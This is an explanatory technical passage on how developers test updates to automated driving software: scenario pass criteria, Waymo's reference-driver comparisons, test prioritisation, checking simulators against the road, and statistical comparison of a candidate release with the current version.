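Suppose the current version starts braking 0.8 seconds after the red lights come on, brakes steadily at 0.22 g, and stops 32 feet from the bus. Its two margins are 0.60 and 0.45, so m, the smaller of the two, is 0.45. The candidate waits 1.9 seconds, brakes at 0.30 g, and stops 23 feet away. Its margins are 0.15 and 0.25, so m is 0.15. Both versions pass, but the candidate has lost two-thirds of the margin, which a list of passes and failures wouldn't show.

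This test needs a counterpart in which the bus is parked with its lights off and the car should keep driving. Otherwise, a candidate that stops for every bus would look perfect. The test also needs variations. Two directions of approach, four speeds, five distances, three kinds of lighting and three numbers of children already make 360 tests, and ten designs of bus would make 3,600. Some of these would be impossible to pass. If the red lights come on when the car is 60 feet from the bus at 30 mph, stopping 20 feet short requires braking at about 0.75 g, even with an instant reaction. Engineers have to remove such a test or give it a different pass criterion.

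### When a fixed rule isn't enough

The school-bus test works with fixed limits because the legal requirement is clear. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) identifies similar requirements in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, such as a minimum following distance. The regulation also prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To test for that, a developer must first show which collisions a driver could reasonably have prevented.

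*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes checking prescriptive rules first. A system that breaks one fails without further evaluation. If it breaks none, assessors weigh how likely and how severe its other failures are. Good average performance therefore can't compensate for driving past a stop arm. This order doesn't settle what to expect of a car when a pedestrian runs out from behind a van, because at some distances no driver could stop. For such cases, developers can use a model of a good human driver as the standard.

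### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

Waymo's collision avoidance testing covers conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping into the road. It excludes the school-bus test, because a car that passes the bus creates the danger itself. It also excludes sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately.

Each scenario runs once with Waymo's software and once with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a reference model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such person exists, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructed fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

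The model's reaction time comes from data on human drivers:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop. It is short when a child darts out, so the model reacts quickly, and longer when a car drifts slowly across its lane. Lowering *a* makes the reference driver react faster and the test harder, and Waymo uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. The model then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a human would have to choose without knowing how each would turn out.

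Waymo counts collisions and, separately, collisions whose estimated probability of causing serious injury reaches a set threshold. The threshold is 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for those involving a child on foot, and 10 per cent for those involving other pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the car and those that occur while it is stationary.

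Engineers add up the results within "safety groups", each defined by the type of conflict and the other road user. Waymo's software has to do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in every group, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. It may do worse than NIEON in an individual scenario. Because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, the totals can't predict a crash rate.

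A group of tests is useful only if it can separate good drivers from poor ones. Waymo checks this by running NIEON with several reaction times and comparing the failure rates statistically. If slower reactions make no significant difference, the tests are too easy or too hard, and engineers add more tests.

The published results date from 2022, before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The suite had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, 48 per cent of them involving pedestrians or cyclists, and Waymo reports that its software met the criteria. The engineering society SAE International published Kusano and colleagues' *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* in April 2026, but its results still come from those two cities and don't cover the releases that Waymo's cars run now.

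The comparison can also miss a regression. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* explains that the NIEON reference driver starts with the tested car's behaviour before the conflict. If a candidate drives past parked cars at 35 mph where the current version drove at 30, the reference driver also starts at 35. Both may then hit a pedestrian whom both would have missed at 30, and the comparison would show no difference. Engineers can detect this regression only by comparing the candidate with the current version.

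In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that it uses a newer reference model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), to assess how well its software avoids crashes. ReD keeps updating its expectations, chooses its own manoeuvre, and can slow down before a conflict develops. Waymo doesn't say whether ReD has replaced NIEON in approving releases and gives no test scores for its software.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) describe the research behind ReD in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver predicts several paths for the other vehicle, at first favouring those that obey the traffic rules. It accumulates "surprise" as events depart from its goals and predictions, and replans completely once the total crosses a threshold. It also takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot between pedals. The researchers, most of whom work at Waymo, adjusted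 the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, a car that turns into the driver's path, and report that it also reproduced human responses in that case. This third test is better evidence than a good fit to the first two. None of the three conflicts involved a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the modelled driver assumed that the other vehicle would not react to it.

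### Running the likeliest failures first

A large suite takes time to run, and an engineer who has made a change wants to learn of any failure within minutes. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CRISP, which starts with the tests that the old version came closest to failing. CRISP takes those margins from the old version's run, so nobody has to recalculate them after each update.

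Bombarda and colleagues simulated an adaptive cruise control, which had to stay at least 20 metres behind the car ahead, and a lane-keeping assistant, which had to stay within a metre of the lane's centre. They combined seven types of vehicle with up to 22 road scenarios to get 224 tests, 133 for the cruise control and 91 for lane keeping. The original software passed all of them. They put the full run at 59 hours, but their times for the two parts, about 15 and 9.5 hours, add up to less than 25.

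They then made five changes by hand:

1. The cruise control could use only 10 per cent of its braking force.
2. It followed at 10 metres instead of 20, with weaker maximum braking.
3. The lane-keeping assistant could use only 10 per cent of its steering.
4. It planned 7 steps ahead instead of 30.
5. It received only a tenth of the true signal for the road's curvature.

They compared CRISP with random order, averaged over five runs, and with AP-DISC, an existing method that starts with tests in which the car's output signals show short, abrupt peaks. Where a cell has three figures, they are for CRISP, AP-DISC and random order, respectively.

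| Update | Failing tests | Position of first failing test | Detection score | Failing tests missed by the most aggressive selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 of 133 | 3 / 2 / 3.2 | 0.67 / 0.66 / 0.49 | 15% |
| 2 | 23 of 133 | 9 / 3 / 2.8 | 0.79 / 0.46 / 0.46 | 4% |
| 3 | 33 of 91 | 1 / 1 / 4.8 | 0.68 / 0.66 / 0.46 | 18% |
| 4 | 25 of 91 | 1 / 1 / 2.6 | 0.63 / 0.70 / 0.53 | 68% |
| 5 | 7 of 91 | 1 / 1 / 13.2 | 0.93 / 0.96 / 0.50 | 0% |

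The detection score measures how early all the failing tests appear, and its usual formula is

APFD = 1 − p/n + 1/(2n)

where p is the average position of the failing tests and n is the number of tests. For update 5, CRISP's score means an average position of 6.6 out of 91, compared with 46 in random order. CRISP's mean score over the five updates was 0.74, against 0.69 for AP-DISC and 0.49 for random order. But AP-DISC found the first failure sooner, after 1.6 tests on average compared with 3.0 for CRISP.

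Random order found the first failure soonest for update 2. Bombarda and colleagues attribute this to how disruptive the change was. It altered the distance that the requirement limits, so the old margins predicted the new failures poorly. Luck probably contributed too, because the five random runs did better than expected. If m of n tests fail, a random order reaches the first failure at position (n + 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 5.6 for this update. CRISP reached its first failure at position nine, later than both the expected and the observed random results. For update 1, the formula gives 2.9, so CRISP's third place was no better than chance.

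Finding the first failure quickly matters more to a programmer, who can stop there and fix the fault, than to reviewers deciding on a release. Reviewers need to know about all the failures, so a better test order only lets them learn about some of them sooner.

CRISP can also skip tests. For each road scenario, it compares the seven vehicles' old margins, and if

largest margin − smallest margin ≤ θ

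it runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies the result to all seven. Raising the threshold θ saves more time but groups vehicles that are less alike. On one stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway the margins differed by only 0.94, so with θ = 5 a single pickup truck stood in for the whole set.

At the highest thresholds, only one vehicle per scenario remained. For update 4 this missed 17 of the 25 failing tests, because vehicles that had behaved alike under the old controller behaved differently once the update made it plan fewer steps ahead. The 17 excludes any failing test that was skipped but whose stand-in failed, since that counted as found. Bombarda and colleagues report time savings of 26 to 30 per cent at these settings. But they also say that all the tests take roughly the same time, in which case running one vehicle in seven should save about 86 per cent. They don't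 explain why the reported savings are so much smaller.

### Why it is harder to select tests for a retrained network

The five changes were crude, and 8 to 36 per cent of the relevant tests failed after each. They were also made to conventional controllers, where it was clear what had changed, so the researchers could skip all the lane-keeping tests after an update to the cruise control.

That shortcut works only if a change affects just the component the engineer edited. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025), a survey of 122 studies, warns that this assumption fails in autonomous systems, where a small code change can spread through perception, planning and control. Retraining a network makes choosing tests even harder, because there is no edited component to match with a set of tests. In the earlier toy model, an engineer who selected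 tests by the update's purpose would have run the bag scenes and missed the crouching pedestrian.

Ordering by margin doesn't require anyone to know what changed, but it still captures only half the problem. By the approximation given earlier, one small training step that lowers the score for scene x makes the car stop braking in scene x′ if

η · ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) > m′

where m′ is the old margin in x′, here the amount by which its score exceeds the braking threshold. For the pedestrian, the left side was 0.138 and the margin 0.10, so the response changed. The old test results supply the margin but not how strongly the two scenes depend on the same weights. A scene with a wide margin can fail if they overlap heavily, and one with a narrow margin can survive if they don't.

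Engineers can approximate the effect of the change by running both versions in open loop on recordings of every test scene. They can then start the closed-loop tests with the scenes in which the outputs differ most. This ranking takes little compute, but it might place a small, steady steering error, like the half-degree one described earlier, low on the list. Other methods predict which tests are dangerous. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions one that uses attributes such as speed, throttle and weather to look for likely collisions. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that forecasting risk found failures in two learned driving models, Interfuser and TransFuser, more efficiently than ranking by proximity alone. However, a test can be dangerous for both versions without revealing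 a difference between them.

Running only selected tests is therefore safest during development, when a missed regression can still turn up later. Before a release, developers should run the candidate through the whole suite. Waymo allows several weeks for the full collision avoidance evaluation of a release candidate, and engineers can use the same tests on individual changes before that. A developer who can't do a full run should at least run a random sample of the skipped tests to estimate how many failures the selection is missing.

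### How a suite loses its value

Keeping the candidate with the best score fits the choice to the tests, as noted earlier, and a rough calculation shows how misleading the winner's score can be. Suppose that twenty candidates would each fail 2 per cent of all relevant situations, and that engineers run them on 1,000 tests and keep the best. Chance alone spreads their results with a standard deviation of

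√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

so the winner will show a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent on average, although on fresh tests it would return to 2. This assumes that the candidates fail independently. Versions of one policy tend to fail the same tests, which makes the effect smaller, but engineers who adjust the training until particular tests pass can make it much larger.

A change in the policy's driving can also stop a test from measuring what it was designed to measure. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps out four seconds after the start, 264 feet from where the car begins. A car doing 30 mph is then two seconds away from her. If the candidate policy approaches at 25 mph, the car is 3.2 seconds away and needs only an ordinary stop. The slower approach may be a real improvement, but the test no longer measures emergency braking. Engineers can instead have the pedestrian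 step out when the car is two seconds away, whatever its speed, but then slowing down early improves the result less. It helps to run both versions and record whether the intended conflict occurred. If it didn't, the run should count as invalid for emergency braking, not as a pass.

Kusano and colleagues describe a new release that had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian scenarios. The older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, whereas the new software braked earlier and harder. Relative to NIEON, whose response had also changed, the difference was one collision. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the group still met its criterion. That may have been right, but the decision depended on people examining the scenarios, because the collision count alone favoured the older release.

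The suite may also lack the situation altogether. Before launching in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo checked its scenario library against 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which another road user had started the conflict. Even after years of development, the library didn't cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but the review included only events from the test drives, so it can't show how many others were still missing.

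### Hidden and refreshed tests

One defence against tuning the policy to the tests is to keep some of them hidden. A separate team holds these tests and tells the developers only how the candidate policy did in each broad group. Each result still leaks a little information, so the team has to limit the number of attempts. When a hidden test reveals a serious fault, the developers need to see the scene to fix it. The test then belongs in the open suite, and the hidden set needs a replacement.

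Refreshing the tests with recent recordings also helps them cover changes on the road, such as a new type of bus or a new junction layout, but it makes results from different months no longer comparable. Kusano and colleagues therefore prefer a fixed set for comparing releases and leave the search for new kinds of failure to other methods. A developer can refresh the tests and still compare releases by keeping a fixed core of tests and running both the current version and the candidate on every new batch.

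Neither the open nor the hidden tests cover a situation that nobody has recorded or imagined. If the hidden tests come from the same cars and triggers as the open ones, they have the same gaps. Rare faults produce few clips even when the fleet encounters them. In the invented fleet of 3,000 cars, a fault that appears once in ten million miles occurs about five times in three months. If the trigger catches a third of those events, a quarterly refresh adds only one or two clips to divide between training and testing.

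## Running the tests in simulation and checking the simulator

A test in the suite fixes the starting scene and the pass criteria, and the simulator supplies the rest, such as how the brakes respond and what the cameras record. Errors in what the simulator supplies can lead it to pass a candidate that would crash on the road, or to fail one that would have driven safely. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm.

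Engineers use three main kinds of simulation: replay of a recorded drive, replay with road users who react, and scenes generated by a learned model.

### Replaying a recorded drive

The simulator starts with a map and the recorded movements of every road user. It shows the candidate the scene, moves the simulated car as the candidate commands, and repeats this, often ten times a second. Unlike in an open-loop test, the candidate controls where its own car goes. All other road users move exactly as they did in the recording.

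An invented example shows where this goes wrong. A car and a van behind it are both doing 30 mph, or 44 feet a second, with 60 feet between them. In the recording, the car starts braking at 2 seconds and the van at 3 seconds, both at 10 feet per second squared (about 0.3 g), and they stop 16 feet apart. The candidate notices the hazard sooner and brakes at 0 seconds, but the replayed van still waits until 3 seconds. Until then the gap in feet is

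60 − 5t²

which leaves 15 feet at 3 seconds, with the van closing at 30 feet a second. Half a second later it hits the car at a relative speed of about 20 mph. A real driver who braked one second after the candidate would have stopped 16 feet behind it, as in the recording.

Engineers can ignore impacts from behind, as Waymo does in its collision avoidance count, but then a candidate that brakes hard for no reason looks harmless. Replay can also hide danger. If the candidate cuts in just ahead of another car, that car keeps to its recorded path, but a real driver might swerve into the next lane. Replay is therefore most reliable when the candidate stays close to the recorded position and speed.

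Simulation is also difficult because an end-to-end policy needs camera images from places the recorded car never went, whereas a planner that takes in a list of objects needs only their positions. Developers can rebuild the scene in 3D from the recorded images and render the new view, but it tends to look worse the further the simulated car moves from the recorded path.

### Replay with road users who react

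Here the simulator also needs a model of how people drive. The candidate can then change what others do as well as where its own car goes. A common choice for vehicles is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research that sets a following car's acceleration to

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed and s the gap ahead. The desired gap s* grows when the car goes faster or closes on the one in front. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use this model for vehicles but leave pedestrians on their recorded paths, so their test can't show whether a pedestrian would step back from an approaching car.

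The formula's basic form describes a driver who responds at once and never looks away. In the braking example, if the van's driver responds after r seconds and brakes as hard as the candidate, the final gap is 60 − 44r feet, so the van hits the car whenever r exceeds 1.36 seconds. The candidate would pass in a simulator that gives every driver a one-second response and fail in one that uses 1.5 seconds. To learn how risky early braking is, engineers have to vary response times as they vary among real drivers. Waymo's *Simulation City*, which describes the simulator the company introduced in 2021, makes this point with a tailgater at a junction, who would brake in time in most randomly varied runs but might be distracted in a few.

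Reactive traffic can also yield too readily. If simulated drivers always give way, a candidate that forces its way into gaps will pass. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that replays real traffic around a simulated car, lists unstable or unrealistic reactions as a drawback of traffic controlled by algorithms.

### Scenes generated by a learned world model

A world model is a network that predicts the next sensor data from the earlier data and the car's action. Engineers start it with a few seconds of a real recording or a description of a scene. The candidate policy chooses an action, the world model generates what the sensors would record next, and the candidate responds. In principle, the candidate's actions can affect everything in the simulated scene, including what comes into view after the car turns a corner.

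The model generates each new frame from ones it has already generated, so errors can accumulate. A cyclist may change shape, or pass behind a van and never reappear. The model may also learn the wrong connection between an action and the scene. If the recorded cars nearly always braked because something was in front of them, the model may respond to needless braking by generating an obstacle, which makes the braking look justified. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a learned simulator can match recorded data well and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path.

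### How small errors compound

A policy with low imitation error on recorded data can still drive badly, because in an open-loop test, as in the earlier half-degree steering example, its mistakes never move the car. When the policy controls the car, a mistake puts the car in a position that the recordings may not contain, where another mistake is more likely.

Suppose a policy makes T = 100 decisions in ten seconds and has a chance ε = 0.001 of a serious error at each one. In an open-loop test, every decision starts from the human's position, so the expected number of bad decisions is

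εT = 0.1

In closed loop, suppose that the policy never recovers from its first error. By decision t it has gone wrong with a probability of about εt, so the expected number of bad decisions is roughly

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ εT²/2 = 5

This is fifty times as many, and doubling the length of the drive would quadruple the number. It is a worst case; a policy that steers back promptly stays near the first figure. An open-loop test with no scenes that call for recovery can't distinguish that policy from one that doesn't steer back promptly.

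Open-loop error can also be high when a policy drives well. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop metrics often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the opposite side from the human driver.

### How well cheaper tests predict closed-loop results

By 2024, researchers had established that distance from the human's path was a poor measure of how well a policy drives. In the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge, the best open-loop entry did badly in closed loop, and Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a small network could match the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset using the car's own speed and acceleration, with no sensor data about the road.

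Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, who recount both studies, examined whether newer metrics do better. They collected published results for models that researchers had tested both on NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded data, and in closed loop on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. NAVSIM replays the other road users and scores a four-second plan as

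collision × road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where the first two terms drop to zero if the plan causes a serious collision or leaves the drivable area.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.81 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.77 |
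| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.02 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven models for plain distance from the human's path. The correlation computed from their published figures is −0.14, but with so few models, neither value differs reliably from zero.

The 0.90 is weaker evidence for someone who has to approve an update, because it depends heavily on the three weakest models, which both tests rank last in the same order. Among the other five, NAVSIM puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order, and a candidate is usually much closer to the current version than these models are to each other. The closed-loop scores also vary by about five points between runs of the same model.

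SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight but ranks only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the scoring rules used for these results exclude slow driving from the driving score, so the reason remains unclear.

Cao and colleagues' pseudo-simulation adds some of what an open-loop test lacks. Before testing any planner, they render camera views from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The planner first makes a plan from the real scene, which earns a score s₁. It then plans again from each rendered position i, which earns sᵢ, and the final score is

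s₁ × Σ wᵢ sᵢ

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the positions nearest to where the planner's first plan ended. The score of a planner that drifts left therefore depends mainly on how well it recovers from positions on the left. All the positions can be run in parallel because the views exist beforehand.

Across 83 planners, the result accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for the best single-stage test. The closed-loop scores came from another simulator, nuPlan, not from the road. The planners also received exact object positions instead of images, so the comparison didn't test whether the rendered views were good enough.

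Open-loop tests may predict closed-loop results better when the models compared belong to one family. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 technical report from Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as the company enlarged one type of model. The relationship did not hold across different types. A developer can check this on its own system by running a dozen past versions through both kinds of test and counting how often the open-loop test favors the version in a pair that does worse in the closed-loop test. Even then, open-loop tests are best used to discard weak candidates early. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, treats open-loop scores as supporting indicators, not as final evidence of driving quality.

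### Comparing the simulator with the road

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same software through the same scene in simulation and with a real car, usually on a test track. Engineers can compare the sensor data, the path and the braking, but the most important comparison for a release is whether both runs give the same pass or fail result. They should count false confidence (a pass in simulation but a failure in the real car) separately from false alarms (the reverse), because false confidence leaves a dangerous fault in the release candidate, while a false alarm mostly wastes time.

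Few studies of the gap between simulation and reality measure safety outcomes such as collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this gap, chosen from 4,195 publications. About three-quarters proposed ways to narrow it, and 222 reported some kind of check, including 132 that compared matched simulated and real data or runs. While 107 studies measured sensor data or perception, only 34 measured safety outcomes, and eight of those reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Three studies covered sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together.

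Measures of realism are easier to obtain. Some compare the statistics of generated and real images, and others compare speeds or following distances in simulated and recorded traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can change a test's result near a braking threshold. In the earlier example, a van driver who responds in 1.3 seconds stops with about three feet to spare. A simulator that adds a tenth of a second of delay would show a crash instead, even if its images were realistic.

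### Unstable results and agreement between simulators

The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, because the timing between the simulator and the driving software varies or because the policy samples at random. Engineers find such tests by repeating them. If a candidate fails a scene in 30 per cent of runs, a single run has a 70 per cent chance of missing the problem, while five runs have about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). More runs give a better estimate of what happens in the simulator, but they can't correct errors in the simulator, such as a simulated van that always brakes too late.

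Comparing simulators can expose errors specific to one of them. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Their method, MultiSim, runs each generated road in two simulators and searches for roads where the car leaves its lane in both. They then ran a sample of these failures five times each in the third simulator and called a failure valid only if the car failed every time.

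On average, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 per cent for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, and 47 per cent for searches in one simulator. Part of MultiSim's lead over single simulators follows from the design, because a failure found in one simulator had to recur in two others to count as valid. The choice of simulators also mattered a great deal. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of the failures were valid for one lane-keeping system but only 25 per cent for another.

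The five-out-of-five rule is a good way to show that a fault is not a quirk of the simulator, but it is unsuitable for clearing a candidate. A fault that appears in 30 per cent of runs would appear in all five, and so be counted, only about once in 400 attempts. Agreement between simulators also does not show that they are right. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share errors, and the study did not include a real car.

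To save time when searching for failures, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast simulator with a detailed one. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict, from details such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, whether the two would produce the same test result. SimFusion uses the fast simulator when the classifier predicts with high confidence that they will agree, and the detailed one otherwise.

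The fast and detailed simulators agreed on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3 per cent for the other, FrenetiX. Most of this agreement was on passes, and only 1.7 per cent of scenarios failed in both simulators. The study's text and its precision figures conflict over whether the fast simulator more often missed failures or raised false alarms. On either reading, it caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed one found. An agreement rate means little without a separate count for failures, because a simulator that passed every scenario would have agreed with the detailed one more often than the fast simulator did.

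Even so, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. It also beat a random choice between the two simulators, by 17 per cent for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent for FrenetiX. The researchers then took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20 per cent failed in the pedestrian-braking tests and 16 per cent in the FrenetiX tests. SimFusion is therefore useful for finding faults during development, but a pass in its fast simulator is weak evidence that an update is ready for release.

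### What Waymo, Wayve and Tesla have presented

Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, have each presented a learned simulator since 2025. Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, generates camera and lidar data together. Wayve's GAIA-2 and GAIA-3 models, both presented in 2025, generate video for several cameras at once, and Wayve promotes GAIA-3 for evaluation. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has described a neural simulator that generates camera video in response to the policy's commands. Tesla uses it to try new policies on old situations.

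The companies' videos show that such models can produce convincing sensor data and change a scene on request, but a video can't establish that the results predict how a candidate will drive on the road. Waymo said that outcomes in its 2021 simulator converged with real ones as it ran more variations, but it gave no error figures. For Waymo's newer model, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest testing unfamiliar viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time, and agreement between sensors. A reviewer should also check how many known road failures the simulator reproduces, using only recordings that its developers kept out of training.

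### When the simulator shares the policy's blind spots

If engineers train the simulator and the policy on the same fleet recordings, both may be wrong about the same things. Suppose that, out of 1,000 rare scenes, the policy mishandles 20 and the simulator misrepresents 100. If the errors are unrelated, about two of the 20 will be among the misrepresented scenes, and the simulator can expose the other 18. If most of the errors come from the same gaps in the recordings, the overlap might be 15, and the simulator could expose only five. The simulator is right about 90 per cent of the scenes in both cases, so engineers couldn't detect the difference from its overall accuracy.

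Waymo's driving model and its simulator share a foundation model, which could add to this overlap. An update can make the problem worse. If a fleet has always braked gently, it has few recordings of how drivers behind it respond to hard braking. Testing a retrained candidate that brakes harder then relies on the part of the simulator with the least data, which is also where the candidate differs most from the current version.

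Engineers can reduce the risk by checking the simulator on recordings that neither model has seen, although these come from the same fleet and may have the same gaps. Outside sources are better for finding those gaps. Waymo says it also draws on national crash data and on studies of ordinary people's driving, which include hard braking and inattentive drivers that its own cars may rarely encounter. A simulator built on hand-written physics is another check, because its errors have different causes. Where its results differ from the learned simulator's, engineers can test that scene on a track.

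These checks become outdated as the policy and the simulator change. Results from matched runs with the current policy may not hold for a retrained candidate that relies on different details of the image. A new simulator release may render rain more accurately but reflections less accurately. Engineers therefore need to run both versions of the policy on the same simulator release, and repeat some of the matched runs when the policy or the simulator changes.

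## Comparing the candidate with the current version case by case

After both versions run through the suite on the same simulator release, engineers have two results for each scenario. They can total the failures to see which version fails less often, but they have to compare the results scenario by scenario to find what the update made worse.

### Four outcomes for each scenario

A paired test runs both versions through the same scenario under the same random conditions so that, for example, a pedestrian steps out at the same moment and a van driver reacts equally slowly in both runs. There are four possible outcomes: both pass, both fail, the candidate passes where the current version failed (a fix), or the candidate fails where the current version passed (a negative flip).

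Keeping the random conditions equal takes some care. A simulator draws its random numbers from a sequence set by a starting number, the seed. If all road users share one sequence and the candidate brakes early, a driver behind it may use up a number meant for a pedestrian, who then behaves differently even though the braking gave them no reason to. Giving each road user a separate sequence prevents this, but some variation may remain. According to *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022), runs in CARLA could never completely reproduce an earlier result.

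Engineers can measure this noise by running the current version against itself. If both versions pass a scenario 90 per cent of the time, a single pair of runs will show a negative flip 9 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and a fix equally often, although neither version is better. Repeated runs let engineers compare pass rates instead of single results. They should repeat the fixes as well as the flips, because otherwise some chance flips will be removed from the count while chance fixes remain.

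### A clear gain with 120 new failures

In an invented suite of 10,000 scenarios, the current version fails 300 and the candidate 240.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 9,580 | 120 | 9,700 |
| Current version fails | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 9,760 | 240 | 10,000 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the 300 scenarios in which the versions disagree. If neither version were better overall, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to be a fix or a negative flip. With b fixes and c negative flips, the test statistic is

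(b − c)² / (b + c) = (180 − 120)² / 300 = 12

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 1,900 comparisons, so the average gain is clear. If the engineers had run each version on its own random set of 10,000 scenarios and found the same totals, the equivalent value would have been only about 6.9, because one set might have been harder than the other.

The negative flip rate is the share of all scenarios that the current version passes and the candidate fails:

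NFR = c / N = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

Half of the candidate's 240 failures are therefore new. The measure comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image classifiers presented at a computer-vision conference in 2021. Its example is a photo collection in which improved software makes mistakes that the old software didn't.

A driving planner's results can flip far more often. When Li and colleagues updated PlanTF, each update changed the result in an average of 26 to 29 per cent of the test scenarios outside the group it targeted, while the pass rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. In the groups of scenarios the planner had already finished training on, it lost 116 passes and gained 117 over 12 series of updates, so the total number of passes was almost unchanged.

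However, the same 12 series lost 146 passes and gained 56 compared with the version in service. Much of the loss had occurred by the time the planner finished training on each group. A developer who compares each candidate only with the previous one can miss such a loss, so the comparison should always include the version the cars are running.

### The school-bus group

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 scenarios involve school buses, and that the candidate newly fails 12 of them and fixes none. At the overall flip rate, engineers would expect only two or three new failures there. The total doesn't reveal this problem, because the candidate shows a clear gain with or without the bus scenarios. Without them, it has 180 fixes and 108 negative flips.

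With only 12 disagreements, engineers should use the exact form of McNemar's test. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either version, the chance of all 12 favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5¹², or about 0.05 per cent.

But engineers who look at enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 50 independent groups have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of groups. Each of the 50 groups then has to meet a limit of 0.1 per cent, which the bus group does. Holm's method starts with the same limit for the strongest result, then relaxes it to a 49th of 5 per cent for the next, a 48th for the one after, and so on. It stops at the first group that misses its limit. Holm's method gives the same overall protection as Bonferroni's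 and never finds fewer differences.

These corrections are better suited to testing a claim of improvement than to searching for harm. If the engineers had divided the suite into 103 groups, the same 12 bus failures would no longer be significant under Bonferroni's rule, even though the cars would still drive past the same number of buses. A group with five new failures and no fixes can't reach the 5 per cent level even without a correction, since 2 × 0.5⁵ is 6.25 per cent. Statistical tests can help engineers decide which groups to look at first, but a non-significant result is a poor reason to ignore a new failure in a group that matters.

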